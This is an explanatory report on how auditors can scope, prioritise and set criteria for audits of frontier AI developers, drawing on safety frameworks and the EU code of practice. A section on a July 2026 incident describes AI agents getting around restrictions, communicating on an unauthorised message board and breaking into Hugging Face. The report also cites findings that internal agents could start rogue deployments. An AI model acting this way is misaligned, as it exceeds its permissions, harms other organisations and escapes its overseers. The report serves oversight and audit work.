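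The auditor then considers what has changed since the last audit. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. Gomez and colleagues use this case to show how quickly a rating can go out of date, and they put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A rating updated once a year could be three releases old. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a new risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The auditor could rate the risks again at the same time.

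How much others rely on a claim also affects its priority for audit. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and releases the model to 500 million people on that basis. The developer also claims that new staff finish an online safety course within a month. If the first claim is false, the decision to release the model was wrong, whereas few decisions outside the company depend on the claim about training.

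A risk that outsiders have already examined is usually a lower priority, because another examination adds less. But the auditor has to read what the earlier reviewers concluded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research and development. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A finding like this is a reason to give the subject more time, at least until the developer has answered it.

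The last factor is whether the auditor can test the risk. This should affect the audit method and the wording of the result more than the risk's ranking, because otherwise a developer could escape scrutiny by keeping poor records.

### Breaking a tie at 15

Gomez and colleagues give an invented risk register for a frontier developer, which shows how ratings can leave the main decision open.

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
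|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Late 2025 |
| A state steals model weights | 15 | Steady | Third quarter of 2025 |
| A model helps someone develop weapons of mass destruction | 15 | Rising | No date |
| Tests miss a dangerous ability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| Insiders misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |

If each rating is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5, a rating of 15 could mean a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5, or the reverse. The auditor should separate the two numbers and put the risk with the higher impact first. This doesn't settle the order if cyber misuse and theft both have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5.

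The rising trend is a reason to examine cyber misuse first. It is one of the reasons the sample audit plan in the same paper gives for beginning with 100 days on the developer's tests of cyber abilities. An outside auditor may instead put weight theft first, because specialist firms such as Irregular already test models' cyber abilities, and no test of a model can show whether a thief could copy its weights. A security certificate helps only if its scope statement includes the servers that hold the weights.

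Because stolen weights come without safeguards, theft would also weaken the defences against the other two risks rated 15. A steady trend is weak evidence when successful thefts may go unnoticed. If outsiders have recently tested the model's cyber abilities and nobody independent has examined how the developer stores its weights, the auditor should put theft first. But if the developer has since trained a model with much stronger cyber abilities, those tests are out of date and cyber misuse should come first. For the weapons risk, the auditor has to find out whether the date is missing because nobody has ever assessed it.

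### Why multiplying the ratings can mislead

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a score of 5 to a risk with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2 scores 8, so it ranks higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the numbers represent, which the score doesn't reflect.

Suppose that a likelihood of 1 means a 1 percent chance per year and a likelihood of 4 means 50 percent. An impact of 5 means $10 billion of damage and an impact of 2 means $1 million. The lower-ranked risk, which scores 5 (1 × 5), then causes an average loss of $100 million per year. That is 200 times the $500,000 average for the risk that scores 8 (4 × 2).

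The ratings only show order, so the steps between them need not be equal. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the auditor should add the ratings instead of multiplying them, and the two risks would tie at 6. But an auditor rarely knows the probabilities well enough to build such a scale, especially for events that have never happened.

A severity floor is a simpler remedy. The auditor does at least a minimum of work on every risk above a stated level of harm, whatever its likelihood. The developer then has less to gain from a low likelihood estimate, although it may argue about severity instead. The auditor can limit that argument by defining the level in concrete terms, such as the Illinois law's figures for casualties and property damage in one incident.

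The minimum time for each severe risk has to fit within the audit's total time. At 25 days each, eight severe risks would use up a 200-day audit, and 25 days might be too few to reach a useful finding on any of them. An auditor with that many severe risks should ask for more time or narrow the question for each one.

### Splitting 200 auditor-days

The developer in this example and all its ratings are invented. An impact of 5 means harm above the Illinois figures, and an impact of 3 means individual deaths. The auditor has 200 days and sets aside 20 to inventory the company's models, hardware and decision-makers and 15 for surprises, which leaves 165.

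| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Days in proportion to product | Days with a severity floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | 3 | 5 | 15 | 38 | 50 |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | 3 | 5 | 15 | 38 | 30 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| AI agents inside the company escape control | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 40 |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | 4 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 20 |
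| Coding assistant deletes users' files | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0 |

The floor gives 25 days to each of the four risks with an impact of 5, which takes 100 of the 165 days. The auditor distributes the other 65 by looking at the remaining factors:

- Theft gets 25 more days, because the developer's security certificate does not cover the servers that store the weights.
- The internal agents get 15 more, because the developer has given them wider permissions since the last audit. The likelihood of 1 was also the developer's own estimate.
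- Cyber misuse gets only 5 more. The risk is rising, but two outside groups have just tested the model.
- Self-harm gets 20, because the developer tells schools that its chatbot is safe for teenagers and nobody independent has checked.

The auditor spends no time on deleted files, because users notice this harm themselves and can complain about it. The auditor notes this omission in the audit report.

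Another auditor could reasonably move ten days from one row to another. The reasons are still useful because a reader can challenge them, and the next auditor can see which have changed. The budget is also small compared with the sample plan from Gomez and colleagues, which assigns 280 days to three subjects within the single risk of cyber misuse. With 25 days, an auditor can answer a narrow question, such as whether a biological-weapons filter worked on one named product, but cannot assess the developer's whole defence against that risk.

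### Models, hardware and governance

After ranking the risks, the auditor has to find the parts of the company that control them. Gomez and colleagues do this by tracing the steps from a cause to the harm and marking each point where a control could stop it. For cyber misuse, the points that concern the model itself are the tests of its cyber abilities and the filter that blocks harmful answers. Other points include the monitoring of users, the incident response team, and the people who decide whether to release the model.

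Brundage and colleagues divide a developer into three parts and want the lead auditor to understand all of them. The first is its models and systems, including unreleased models, cheaper or smaller versions, versions with different safeguards for particular customers, and the filters and security systems around these models.

Computing hardware is easier to overlook. The auditor needs to know how much the developer has, who can access it and what it is running. Suppose a developer's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in one quarter, but its list of training runs and services accounts for only 85 million. The other 15 million hours could be a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed model. Either way, the developer's account of its activity is incomplete.

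Governance covers who makes decisions, how staff respond to incidents, and whether they feel able to raise problems. It also affects how far the auditor can trust the other evidence. For example, a safety assessment deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on releasing the model by a set date.

Good governance documents do not guarantee working controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix known security flaws. They also point out that results about models go out of date fastest, because models and attack methods keep changing, while decision-making structures change slowly and cost less to examine. An auditor could therefore review governance once a year and repeat model tests after each major change.

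Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended the same focus on whole companies for regulation, arguing that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. It pointed out that US law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

### Four ways to misjudge the whole from a part

An audit can reach a correct finding about one system and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

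An audit has "portfolio blindness" when it examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A developer's main chatbot may have strict safeguards, while a partner's preview version has few and an internal research model has none. The auditor can reduce this problem by making an inventory of the developer's systems before choosing what to test, and checking it against the hardware records.

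"Configuration drift" occurs when the system around the model changes. The weights may stay the same while the developer relaxes a filter, adds internet access, or sends some users' requests to another model. A test from March may then reveal little about the product in April. The auditor should record the exact configuration tested, confirm that it matches what people are using, and state which changes would invalidate the finding.

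Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse to write a complete attack program but agree to write each of five harmless-looking pieces, which an automated tool then assembles. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the overall risk low. In both cases the auditor has to test the whole system under realistic conditions.

The fourth mistake is to examine the wrong security boundary. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave its training systems and stored weights more exposed. An attacker who steals the weights doesn't need to get past the public service's protections. An auditor who examined only the public service could accurately report that it is well protected and still miss the larger risk.

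### The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, taking actions on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet. They got around the restrictions, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model built only for internal use.

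Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

An audit limited to public products would almost certainly have missed these problems. OpenAI reported that the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. An auditor who had tested only that configuration would have greatly underestimated the risk in the research setting.

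OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have asked for a list of all activity on the research hardware and checked which parts were monitored.

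There were also governance failures. One team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only about a week after it happened.

For these reasons, the auditor should include training, testing and internal deployment in the scope, even if the developer will never release the model. The outside investigation of the July incident does not remove that need, because it excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problems.

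METR had already documented dozens of other incidents, The Decoder reported, in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

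That assessment is a useful precedent for choosing a scope. METR examined only one kind of risk, but it had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. It also designed the assessment to happen periodically instead of before each release. But the companies kept considerable control. Each could withdraw without public notice, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. An auditor using the same scope should negotiate stronger terms.

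### The case for examining only the model

A narrower audit would examine one model shortly before or after its release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading developers, describes how outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, review its methods and reasoning, or try to defeat its safeguards. It considers these assessments particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold. The Forum's report helps show what model assessments can do, but it does not cover broader audits, so it offers little evidence of any objection to examining the whole company.

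Several of the forum's points favour a narrow scope. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and few people know both how to test AI and enough about biology or cyberattacks. An auditor with 30 days may learn more by concentrating on one dangerous ability than by interviewing every department. The forum also wants assessors to receive only the information they need, because each extra person with access to sensitive systems creates a security risk. A company-wide audit increases that risk, and a badly protected auditor could be easier to attack than the developer.

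Gomez and colleagues add that model tests examine the source of the danger directly, and that a fix to the model can benefit every product that uses it. Many developers already have outsiders test their models, so they have much of the equipment and procedure they need. But Gomez and colleagues also rate these tests as the most expensive kind of audit work and the quickest to go out of date, and note that they don't protect against the theft of weights.

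A model-level audit is a good choice when someone needs to know about one model's abilities, or when the budget would make a company-wide audit superficial. It cannot show that the developer manages its risks well, because it leaves out other models, stored weights and most internal decisions. For a company with dozens of internal models, the auditor should put the tested model's name, version and configuration in the report's title, and refuse any wording that extends the result to the company.

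## Using the developer's own safety framework and the EU code of practice as criteria

Once an auditor has chosen a risk focus, the developer's own safety framework is usually the first place to look for criteria. State laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Frameworks also address dangers particular to frontier models, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, which general standards seldom cover. And because the company chose the commitments itself, it has little basis to object when an auditor checks them.

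*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, explains that the state deliberately trusts companies to design their own risk management and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. One choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

### What current frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. In most of these frameworks, the developer's central promise is to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Other parts cover who accepts the remaining risk, when outsiders take part, and how the company changes the framework.

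The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, 8 July), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026, published 28 May) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1, 17 April). A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models |
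| Thresholds | Four, described in words | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | "Critical" levels for severe harm, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Safeguards | Keeps or improves its current protections against weapons misuse; many stronger measures are only recommendations to the whole industry | Chosen to suit the model and its release | A recommended security level for each critical level, and a safety case before the release of a model that has reached one |
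| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An advisory group makes recommendations; no final decision-maker named | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Regular checks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; outside review of procedures about once a year | Assessment of the framework every 12 months | Review of the framework, and of adherence to it, at least once a year |

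An auditor assessing cyber misuse would find no threshold for it in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and says may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. Cyberattacks are covered in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves as its framework under California law.

OpenAI also has two documents. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its own approach, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer document is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses in the EU, so the auditor should ask for the full version. The audit report should name the source document for each criterion, because breaking a voluntary policy is not necessarily illegal.

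### Three real commitments

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" describing the dangers of its models and how it limits them. An auditor can detect a breach from the publication dates alone. If one report appeared on 1 March and the next on 20 September, Anthropic was late. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with "at least 200" employees. The auditor can check this against a distribution list, but neither check shows whether the report is accurate.

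Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but it can also proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Suppose a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks while its weights have weaker protection than the company recommends. The auditor cannot report a breach from that alone. The company broke its framework if it went ahead without first assessing the weaker protection. If it did make that assessment, the auditor can only judge the reasoning, and needs another criterion to do so.

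OpenAI writes in its safety framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It could not breach this sentence even if it never consulted anyone. OpenAI also commits to publishing material changes to the framework within 30 days. An auditor can check whether it met that deadline, although the company has some room to argue about which changes are material.

### Vague words and management's discretion

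Many commitments are harder to classify than these. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Those scores predate the 2026 frameworks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still make release depend on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

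Numerical limits solve only part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that xAI had set two, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. An auditor could easily find a breach of either limit. But a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass, and so would one that answered 49 of 1,000 restricted questions, even if those 49 were the most useful to someone making a weapon.

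Developers also reserve judgements for their own managers. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy" of a risk assessment. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. An auditor can still check whether the right people made the decision, what evidence they had, and whether they decided before the model went into use.

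An auditor can also check whether a developer applies its framework consistently. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating models as over a threshold when there is such doubt. An auditor could look for other models that OpenAI's staff had similar doubts about and check whether the company treated them the same way.

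Under its framework, Google DeepMind may consider what competitors' models can do and how well they are protected when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind could accept more risk from its own model without changing the framework. The auditor should record which competing models the company relied on for each decision.

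### Changes during the audited period

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An auditor covering that calendar year would need at least six texts, including the one in force in January. The differences between versions can change an audit's findings. Before 8 July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but since then sharing them with 200 employees has been enough. Sharing a report with 250 people out of a much larger staff would therefore have breached the policy in June but complied with it in August.

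A developer that breaks a rule in its own framework can respond by loosening the rule. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but an auditor who read only the new version of the framework would not know that the company had missed the old deadline.

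The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned some stronger security measures from commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, and would rather the company state its limits honestly than make promises it would not keep. Even so, conduct that would have violated the policy before the rewrite could comply with it afterward.

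If the developer changes its framework during the audit period, the auditor can judge each event by the version in force at the time and list every commitment the developer weakened. Without that list, readers might take unbroken compliance as evidence that safety had stayed the same.

### The neutrality objection

Audit criteria should be free from bias, but a developer that writes its own framework can set a threshold just above its latest model's score, leave out an awkward risk, or promise only what it already does. Williams and Freund similarly think Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" in its new reports, because outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

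This objection matters less for narrow findings. Whether a company published its report on time is a factual question, regardless of who chose the deadline. The objection matters much more if the auditor also concludes that the company has its risks under control.

Fixing the framework's version and the meaning of its vague terms before testing begins prevents the developer from moving a threshold after its model has crossed it. But this doesn't help if the threshold was too lenient from the start. The auditor therefore has to test both whether the developer keeps its commitments and whether keeping all of them would limit the risk enough.

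To judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, an auditor needs criteria from outside the company. Otherwise the auditor is only replacing the developer's opinion with its own. Other developers' frameworks are the weakest source of criteria, since the whole industry may have set its standards too low. METR (2025) has published a model framework, drawn mainly from the EU code of practice, which an auditor could use to spot parts missing from the developer's framework. The auditor could also use risk-management standards or the code itself.

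### Outside reviews of compliance

The most detailed plan for checking a developer against its own framework comes from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews and cover only compliance. They suggest three ways for a reviewer to assess it:

- apply the framework as written;
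- translate it into a list of controls, and check whether the company has implemented each one;
- translate it into a list of processes, and check whether each has reached a target level of maturity.

For example, Anthropic commits to "promptly investigate" staff reports of possible breaches of its policy. A reviewer applying the text as written would have to decide case by case what counts as prompt. Under the control method, the reviewer and the company might agree beforehand that someone must open each case within five working days, and the reviewer would check the dates against that limit. Under the process method, the reviewer would assess whether the company handles reports haphazardly or follows an established procedure that it measures and improves. The control method gives the clearest result, but the reviewer and the company set the five-day limit themselves, so the audit report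 has to disclose it.

Homewood and colleagues also compare possible reviewers. The four largest accounting firms have plenty of experience with compliance but little with frontier AI, while firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. Their most thorough design adds subject experts to an accounting firm, gives them access to technical systems as well as documents, and repeats the review every year. In their cheapest design, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company publicly acknowledges only that a review took place, so outsiders would learn almost nothing.

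A review can also go wrong because employees withhold information for fear of retaliation, or because reviewers want to keep a large client. Reviewers can themselves become a security risk. The paper describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

The paper suggests that reviewers list every vague commitment that the company needs to define better. Companies could also replace "may" with a condition, such as a test result that would oblige them to consult an outside expert. If nobody can tell whether the company kept a commitment, the reviewer can report that compliance could not be determined.

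Anthropic now commits to an outside review on "approximately an annual basis", and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A favourable result would therefore not show whether the policy is adequate. The word "approximately" also leaves it unclear whether a gap of 15 months would be a breach.

### What risk-management standards add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a paper from Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. The comparison helps show which outside criteria could fill the gaps.

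Developers often do not define "risk" or explain why they put a threshold where they did. They also seldom explain what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm, so it is unclear whether one company's top tier for cyberattacks represents the same level of risk as its top tier for biological weapons. Most AI thresholds describe a scenario without giving a rate, whereas aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

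The general standards are often abstract and were not written for frontier AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a developer may release many models in that time. Ziosi and colleagues note that the general standards do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents and rarely include independent stress tests, both of which appear in some developers' frameworks. Developers have also devised quick tests that trigger a deeper evaluation when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability.

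An auditor can take the threshold from the framework and use the standard to ask how the developer justified it. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model completes 60 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The auditor would ask for the reasoning that links 60 percent to an estimate of real harm, and could report a gap if the developer had none. But the auditor could not use the standard to determine whether 40 percent would have been a better threshold.

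The comparison covers frameworks from 2025, and developers have since changed some of them. OpenAI, for example, now says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories. It doesn't give the estimates in its public framework, so the auditor should request them.

### Legal status of the EU code

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to this small group of providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could become a minimum standard and shape what people expect of developers elsewhere.

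Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of the EU code of practice. That gives the code a better claim to neutrality than any developer's own framework, but an auditor still has to check whether each clause is clear enough to use as a criterion.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

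The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies after their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

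An auditor can report that a developer did not carry out a particular measure in the code, but should leave it to the Commission and the courts to decide whether the developer broke the law. The fines are for breaking the Act, and a developer may be able to comply with the Act in ways other than following the code. If a developer has not signed the code, the auditor can use it only as a comparison.

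### Which of the ten commitments an auditor can test

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Most combine a step that an auditor can check with a standard that calls for judgement.

| Commitment | What an auditor can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Assessment at least every 12 months | Whether the framework is state of the art |
| 2. Identifying risks | Covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether other risks belong on the list |
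| 3. Analysing risks | Model evaluations and risk estimates exist for each risk | Whether the methods were good enough |
| 4. Accepting risks | Measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 5. Safety measures | The promised measures are in place | Whether they are appropriate |
| 6. Security measures | A stated goal names the attackers to defend against | Whether the protection is adequate |
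| 7. Model reports | Updates every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Whether an exception applies |
| 8. Responsibility for risk | Somebody holds each of four responsibilities | Whether the company has a healthy risk culture |
| 9. Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the model caused the harm |
| 10. Records | Keeps documents for at least ten years | Whether the records are complete enough |

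The deadlines in Commitment 9 are probably the easiest to test. A provider has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The time runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so the auditor needs internal messages as well as the report. If engineers discovered a theft of weights on 3 May and the company recorded it as discovered on 9 May, a report on 12 May would appear on time but be four days late.

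Commitment 4 of the code answers the neutrality objection only in part. It requires a provider to define measurable tiers, so an auditor could object to a tier defined only by the word "severe". But the provider still chooses where each tier begins. A tier based on xAI's limit of one dishonest answer in two would be measurable, and the code gives no figure that would rule it out.

### Comparing responsibility for risk

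On some points the code is more specific than a developer's published framework. Commitment 8 requires a provider to define four responsibilities, allocate them, and describe the allocation in its framework. The responsibilities are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. An auditor can therefore check whether a person or body is assigned to each.

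Google DeepMind's equivalent is a short governance section, which states that responsibilities "are clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but names nobody. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls this section thin. The auditor would have to leave all four rows blank if using only the public text. OpenAI does slightly better, because it names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the body that oversees systemic risk in the EU.

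A company may leave a row blank in a public document but name the people responsible in a fuller version, so a blank row does not prove a breach. The auditor should ask for the fuller version and then interview the people it names. If the person listed as responsible for cyber risk has never heard of the role, the company has not assigned that responsibility in practice.

The same commitment requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concludes that the rule on allocating responsibilities most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. An auditor could take criteria from the checklist, as long as the audit report identifies them as guidance and not as part of the code.

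## Criteria for what models can do and how they behave

Under the EU code, providers must define measurable risk tiers but can choose the measure, so an auditor still has to look for criteria for judging a model. Some criteria cover how to conduct a test, including who runs it, which version of the model is tested, and how many attempts the model gets, while others set the result needed to pass. Published guidance now covers the conduct of tests fairly well, but pass marks are rare, and developers wrote most of them.

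The table gives a rough judgement of how firm the criteria are for each focus.

| Focus | Criteria available | How firm they are |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds in words, many benchmarks, several outside testers | Fairly firm for showing that a model has reached a threshold, weak for judging its safeguards |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds in words, plus some numerical cut-offs based on expert surveys | Precise numbers with an uncertain link to real harm |
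| Automated AI research | Sets of research tasks, largely the developers' own | Weak, because the tasks change with each generation of models |
| Unintended behaviour | Error rates compared with an earlier model; outside reviews of written risk arguments | Weak, with no agreed maximum rate |
| Harm to users | The developer's own policies, and comparisons with an earlier model | Weakest, with no agreed threshold or pass mark |

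### Rules for running a test

Developers' frameworks typically assess a model in two stages, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains in its technical report on outside assessments. Capability assessments test whether the model can do something dangerous, and mitigation assessments test whether the safeguards work. The Forum's report on cyber risk uses the same two stages and adds a classification of cyber risks and thresholds. An auditor can use these reports as a checklist and count a file as incomplete if it has a capability assessment but no mitigation assessment. But the Forum's members are the companies under audit, and it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

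AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets conditions on an evaluator's independence and access. If an evaluator meets them all and finds that a model gives dangerous help in half of all attempts, readers have a reason to trust that figure, but they can't use AEF-1 to decide whether half is too many.

Governments have also written guidance for outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, so it has a better claim to neutrality than an industry report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state which risk they are testing and whether the test represents ordinary users, experts or attackers. According to the UK's AI Security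 Institute (AISI), France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to work out first which decision the result will inform. This guidance helps an auditor judge whether a test was suitable, but not whether the model passed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Developers cannot train their models on test questions they haven't seen, so the scores should be more trustworthy. An auditor would still need to decide what score is acceptable.

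AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes how it combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, explains that testers attack the deployed agent, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, and the agent must be recertified every year. The quarterly testing would roughly match the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues estimated between major model releases.

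AIUC-1 is meant to be used alongside SOC 2, a type of report on a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 covers the organisation, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent's behaviour. The pairing is useful for businesses that buy agents, but less useful for a frontier audit because the vendor chooses which agent to certify. A certificate for a customer-service agent is no evidence about an unreleased model in the same company's research systems.

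### A capability audit in six steps

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities is documented well enough to show how an auditor would check a capability rating. After initial doubts in August 2026, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework, and released the model two days later.

| Step | A criterion the auditor can attach | What needs expert judgement |
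|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each term has a written definition that predates the results | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| Threat | Every listed threat has at least one test and one safeguard | Whether the list is complete |
| Test | Targets, versions and scoring match the threshold's wording | Whether success in a laboratory means success in the world |
| Drawing out full ability | Minimum attempts, hours, tools and computing budget; refusals removed | Whether a better team would have got more from the model |
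| Safeguards | A maximum failure rate against attackers of stated skill | What rate is low enough |
| Conclusion | It names the model version and goes no further than the tests | How to weigh results that conflict |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. A model meets the first if it finds and exploits zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It meets the second if it devises and carries out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. An auditor can check from logs whether a person helped, but "many", "hardened" and "novel" are much harder to check without definitions.

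In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating covers two threats: criminals who use the model, and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. These need different tests, because a high refusal rate for criminal requests doesn't show how the model behaves when a security barrier blocks an ordinary task.

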